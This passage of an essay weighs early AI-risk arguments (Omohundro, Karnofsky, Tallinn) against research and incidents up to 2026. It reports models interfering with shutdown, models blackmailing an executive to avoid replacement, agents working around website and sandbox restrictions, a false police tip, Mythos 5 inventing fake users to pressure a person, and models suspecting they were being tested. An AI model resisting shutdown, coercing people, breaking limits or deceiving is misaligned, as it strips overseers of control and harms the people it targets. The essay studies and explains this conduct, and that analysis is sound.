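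Companies then trained models specifically to work as agents, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software. By 2026 people were routinely giving them jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The basic design is still a loop:

1. A program sends the model its goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open.
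3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The program goes back to the first step, until the model reports that it has finished.

A model on its own only produces text, so the same model can be a tool in one application and an agent in another. As Karnofsky argued, programmers could separate calculating from acting, but he was wrong to think that few people would be tempted to combine them.

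People joined them up gradually, and partly in the way he recommended. Critics had told him that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could ask permission at first, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen those steps work. Programmers have treated coding assistants in much the same way. Early assistants suggested one line of code at a time, later ones asked before running each command, and many users now let them run commands without asking. Each change was sensible given the previous one, and together they turned a tool into an agent.

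This shows that Karnofsky's prediction about what people would build was wrong. It also greatly weakens his criticism of Omohundro, because a large share of AI use now involves systems that fit Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system. But the claim that tools were possible is true, since companies built very capable ones and hundreds of millions of people used them.

His claim that tools are safer also holds, within limits. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when investigators asked whether an attack would do harm. If it had only answered questions, the stranger's project would have been safe. A tool can still help a malicious user, as he and Tallinn agreed, and it can mislead an honest one. But at least one person has to read the plan and decide to go ahead, and may notice what is wrong with it.

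### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Researchers can now put an AI agent in the same position as Omohundro's chess robot, about to be unplugged, and count how often the agent resists.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish, and it could either accept this or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to.

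How often models resisted depended heavily on how clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown and how strongly the text suggested that their own survival was at stake. They were also less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, because companies generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

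Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, thought the models might be confused. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they pointed out that an early version of the experiment gave the models conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is strong evidence against a fixed desire to survive in those models. Confusion is a less convincing explanation of the 97%, since that model was plainly told not to interfere.

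The result resembles Omohundro's prediction in that an interrupted task was enough to produce resistance, without a fear of death. It differs in that the models do give weight to instructions, though unreliably. One sentence about priorities would not have changed the chess robot's behavior, because its utility function gave no weight to what the roboticist wanted.

A second experiment used a threat of replacement. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, made each model an email assistant at an invented company. From the company's messages, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that the same executive was having an affair. In one version the models resorted to blackmail at these rates:

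| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

No model blackmailed anyone in a control version where nobody planned to replace the model and the company's aims did not conflict with the model's. The threat therefore mattered, and the models were not just using any secret they came across. Models sometimes also resorted to blackmail when they were threatened with replacement but the company's aims matched the goal in their instructions. Goals alone do not easily explain this, because a model acting only on that goal would have had less reason to resist being replaced.

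These percentages are very weak evidence of how often AI agents blackmail people in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately closed off gentler options and placed the compromising email where the model would find it. They also said they knew of no such case in real use.

### Restrictions as obstacles

People can stop a machine by shutting it down or, far more often, by refusing it access to a website or a file. Omohundro had warned that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve.

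Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

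These incidents are better evidence than the blackmail experiment in one way, because no researcher had designed them to provoke the behaviour. They are also less dramatic, since nobody was threatening to replace Claude and it had nothing obvious to gain from a murder investigation. It kept pursuing its task despite an obstacle.

Newer models overstep such limits less often in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

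A fall from about two in five to one in thirty is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected a test, and nobody has yet worked out how much.

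### Why the models resist

The behaviour has at least four possible explanations, and they are compatible with one another.

A model may reason from its goal, as Omohundro's robot does, and keep the computer on so that it can finish the problems. This account fits the Palisade experiment fairly well but the blackmail experiment only in part. It also does not explain why the position of an instruction matters.

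Reinforcement learning may instead have taught models a habit of getting past obstacles. Training rewards a model for completing its task, and many of the obstacles it meets, such as error messages and missing files, are ones it should get past. If training rarely includes obstacles that the model should respect, the model may learn to treat prohibitions the same way. This explains the October incidents best, because the habit would produce them whether or not anything threatened the model. It would also help explain reward hacking, where the obstacle is a faulty test.

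Models also learn from human writing, including decades of stories in which a computer fights the people who want to switch it off. An executive with a secret who plans to shut down the AI that afternoon could be a character in one of these stories. A model that continues the story in the usual way will commit blackmail without wanting to survive. The effect of wording on shutdown resistance supports this explanation, since hints about survival make the text read more like fiction. The explanation works less well for sending tips to a police website.

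Finally, the tests may be so artificial that models don't take them seriously, but Lynch and colleagues found evidence against this. They sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what it wrote about its situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If it had been playing along with an exercise, it should have blackmailed him more often when it said it was being tested. What a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, but the incidents on real websites also show that the problem extends beyond invented companies.

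This behaviour probably comes more from habit and imitation than from deliberate reasoning about survival. This is more encouraging for the near future than Omohundro's theory, because developers can train a habit away, while his robot would resist any attempt to change its goals. The explanation also fits his definition of a drive, which covers only what happens by default. But a habit of getting past obstacles, including people who want to stop the agent, does more damage as the agent gets better at it.

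## Was it too early to judge or to act?

Nobody could have run the shutdown experiments in 2011, because no program was capable enough to take part. Many early readers decided the whole subject was premature. They usually believed both that human-level AI was a long way off and that nobody could usefully work on its dangers until it was closer. Either belief can be true without the other. For example, an engineer who expects a dam to fail in fifty years can start strengthening it today.

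### Forecasts from 2011

Kruel asked his interviewees when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that politics and the economy went well and no catastrophe got in the way. Twenty of them gave a full set of dates, and AI Impacts reports the medians. Shane Legg's own dates were earlier at every level:

| Chance that human-level AI exists | Median of 20 interviewees | Legg |
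|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2050 |

Most of the people Kruel interviewed found extinction implausible, even though the typical interviewee who gave dates thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2035. So a belief that such AI was far off can't fully explain their lack of concern. However, the group included many AGI researchers, who had chosen their field because they thought it could succeed.

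On the last day of 2011, Legg also repeated an earlier forecast for the arrival of human-level AI. He used a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with its mean at 2028 and its mode, the most likely year, at 2025. The even-odds date falls between the two, at about 2027 when measured from the day he wrote, so Legg was giving nearly even odds that human-level AI would exist by now. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these, but nobody had combined them. In 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm.

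Whether Kruel's condition has now been met depends on the subject. AI writes software at a professional level, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that settles one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Engineering and experimental science are harder to judge because they need laboratories and factories as well as ideas. Even so, Legg's dates have held up well, and 2035 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

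The AAAI panel had drawn comfort from the field's somewhat disappointing progress. That progress had indeed been disappointing, but within four years it proved a poor guide to the future. Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, explained why. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers did not predict their success, and many had moved on to other methods. Evidently, a field can make disappointing progress for twenty years even when it already has a method that would work with enough computing power and data.

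### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Forecasters had much better information by 2025, and most still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

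| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
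| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

The researchers made the most striking error. They had published at the field's top conferences, yet their forecast was 28 years too late for something that happened less than two years after they made it. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

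Todd blames part of his error on reading a curve as a straight line. Suppose a score doubles at every test: 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64%. Someone who sees it go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each time will predict 12% for the sixth test.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI 2027 scenario described an unusually fast path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had described. They later raised the figure to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent public predictions whose deadlines have passed and counts four as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter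 than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

Large groups' best guesses have thus mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, while individuals who announced an early date have often overestimated it. Which group expects faster progress varies more than Todd's account suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than experts did. Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

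A reader in 2009 could reasonably have guessed that human-level AI was decades away, but such guesses were too unstable to be a good reason to feel safe. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, according to AI Impacts, researchers' expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier.

### Designing Facebook before the internet

In their 2011 phone call, Tallinn told Karnofsky he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave strangely. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to "design Facebook before the Internet was in use", or even before anyone had built a computer. Tallinn answered "True", then gave his comparison with a terminal disease. He did not dispute Karnofsky's estimate of the chances, but he defended the decision to try.

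Karnofsky proposed a test. If the Singularity Institute understood something about AI that others didn't, it should be able to sell a harmless product along the way, such as speech recognition or translation. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn replies that nobody demands a second use for the cure to a fatal illness. This misses the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether the research was on the right track. A dying patient choosing among a dozen untested cures would urgently need to know which ones were promising.

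Yudkowsky gave a better argument for starting early in his 2006 chapter. He wrote that nobody could invent Friendly AI at the moment it was needed and add it to a finished design, and that the people who would do the work had to start training years ahead. Legg, who took the danger seriously, saw a "chicken and egg" problem. He told Kruel that some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until people had a concrete understanding of AGI. A LessWrong reader replied that researchers could study a range of designs and check that all of them were safe before building any, but this assumes that they can pick the right range.

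Karnofsky expected later researchers to have much better concepts, which would make the Institute's work obsolete. He told Tallinn that a program could learn chess by trial and error because its makers knew the rules, but that learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the world. He thought people would probably have to work out what intelligence consists of and write it down. If he had been right, safety researchers could have waited for that theory and built on it. Companies instead trained neural networks on human writing, then by trial and error on tasks that a computer could check. Researchers today can run far better experiments than in 2011, but they still don't have the theory Karnofsky expected.

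### What the early work left behind

The ideas have lasted better than the mathematics. The term "alignment" has mostly replaced "Friendly AI", but researchers still talk about orthogonality, instrumental convergence and takeoff. The monitoring programs that companies use to watch their agents resemble Tallinn's tripwires, though the training data of a model trained on the internet probably includes descriptions of them.

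The Institute's main technical hope was to prove that an AI would keep its goal through every change to its own code. For this it wanted a decision theory under which a machine could trust its modified successor. One obstacle comes from Löb's theorem of 1955, which implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If an AI accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, it will reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and each generation will have to reason more weakly than the one before. Researchers at the Institute published partial solutions from 2013 onwards.

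This work has played little part in training current models. A proof of that kind needs a goal written as a formula and code that people can reason about, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. Karnofsky had warned Tallinn that the research assumed a hard takeoff in "a specific programmatic form", with a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn granted that it could take other forms.

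The method that did shape today's models came out of experiments. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and three colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers. Companies later trained language models on human judgements in much the same way. Neural networks in 2011 were not yet good enough to learn from such feedback, so Karnofsky was right about the tools. Yudkowsky was partly right about the people, since Legg had been calling AI his number one risk for years and Christiano had written a paper with Yudkowsky on a problem closely related to Löb's theorem.

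Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to produce intelligence, and neither he nor Bostrom foresaw that machines would learn from human writing. But in his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky did identify one of the main problems with neural networks, their opacity, and complained that the people who developed them had not been thinking about friendliness.

The early work also encouraged people to build AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling an opponent, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even half right, Amodei had reason to warn in 2011 that people trying to defuse a bomb might set it off.

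### How researchers' opinions changed after 2009

Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Eric Horvitz, recalled that its members wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field and struck them as alarmist. Five years later, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that somebody else would supply a description of the surroundings. He described the Stanford car that crossed the Mojave in 2005 as driving around "blind". Once programs could see and hear, researchers could apply decades of other work to the real world.

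Selman was still unsure about language. His example was a ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Working out whether "it" means the ball or the table requires some knowledge of Styrofoam. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

Horvitz, Selman's co-chair, changed his view less. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) made loss of control one of eighteen topics for a century-long programme at Stanford, and asked whether it was possible and how it might happen. He thought people should study these fears even if they turned out to be unwarranted. But he still expected slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for example, to be the bigger problem.

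In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the survey, which was then the largest of the field. One question was about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

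Only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Self-selection can matter a great deal in other groups, such as the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who gave a mean of 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

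The 5% figure is useful because it disproves the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, but AI Impacts does not treat it as a reliable forecast. The survey's median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023, even though researchers had come to expect human-level AI much sooner.

By 2026 open concern had spread among the people who build the leading models. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier work, though people can support such a policy for reasons other than fear of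 extinction.

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto laboratory built the network that started the current boom. In November 2026, Hinton told an audience in the same city that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

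Christiano spoke at the same event. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk over the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In a podcast published on 16 November, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the risk is 10% in the first year and 50% over all three, it must be about 25% in each of the other two, so he must expect the danger to grow quickly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His figures, like Tallinn's "double digits", are personal judgements.

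### Researchers who remain unconvinced

At least half of those who answered the 2023 question put the risk at 5% or lower, and some put it at zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell have given detailed reasons for doubting the larger claims about AI. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between them, includes the objection that AI systems "can't see outside the box they're in". In its example, a chatbot plays several rounds of rock-paper-scissors and always goes first, so the human sees its move before choosing. The chatbot types "rock" and the human types "paper". When asked how the human keeps winning, the chatbot suggests that the human may be good at reading robot minds.

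Newer models are far more capable than the chatbots in that conversation, so the example is weak evidence of what AI can now do. The underlying complaint is still more relevant. Mythos 5 also failed to understand what lies outside the box when it attacked a real person's project while insisting that the person was simulated. But this failure made a capable system more dangerous.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have also argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and people can decide how much power to give AI. AI has so far had no large effects on output or employment, which fits their view well. Their view fits AI companies less well, because these companies adopt new models at once and use them to build the next ones, so a sudden change, if one comes, will probably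 start there.

### Whether arguments or events changed people's minds

The main texts were already in print when the AAAI panel met, but they did not persuade it. Selman attributes the later change to technical and commercial events, and lists no new argument about goals or drives. The comments under *Pacing the Frontier* follow the same pattern. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote of being surprised "again and again" by how rapidly it advances. Some survey respondents had hardly thought about the subject, so their 5% estimate cannot have come from a close reading of Omohundro.

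AI progress convinced Hinton that superintelligence was near, but the same results delighted other people, so progress alone doesn't explain why anyone should be afraid. Hinton thinks the prospect is bad news because "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. This is the old argument that Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, though Hinton may have first encountered it elsewhere.

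Christiano had accepted much of the argument long before. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit. In November 2026 he cited recent evidence: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and METR's findings about Anthropic. In Toronto he also described how Mythos 5 had invented fake users to put pressure on a stranger. The mathematical results show only that AI is becoming more capable, while the fake users are evidence about whether a capable AI will do what people want. Tallinn and Karnofsky had no experiments on that question to consult in 2011.
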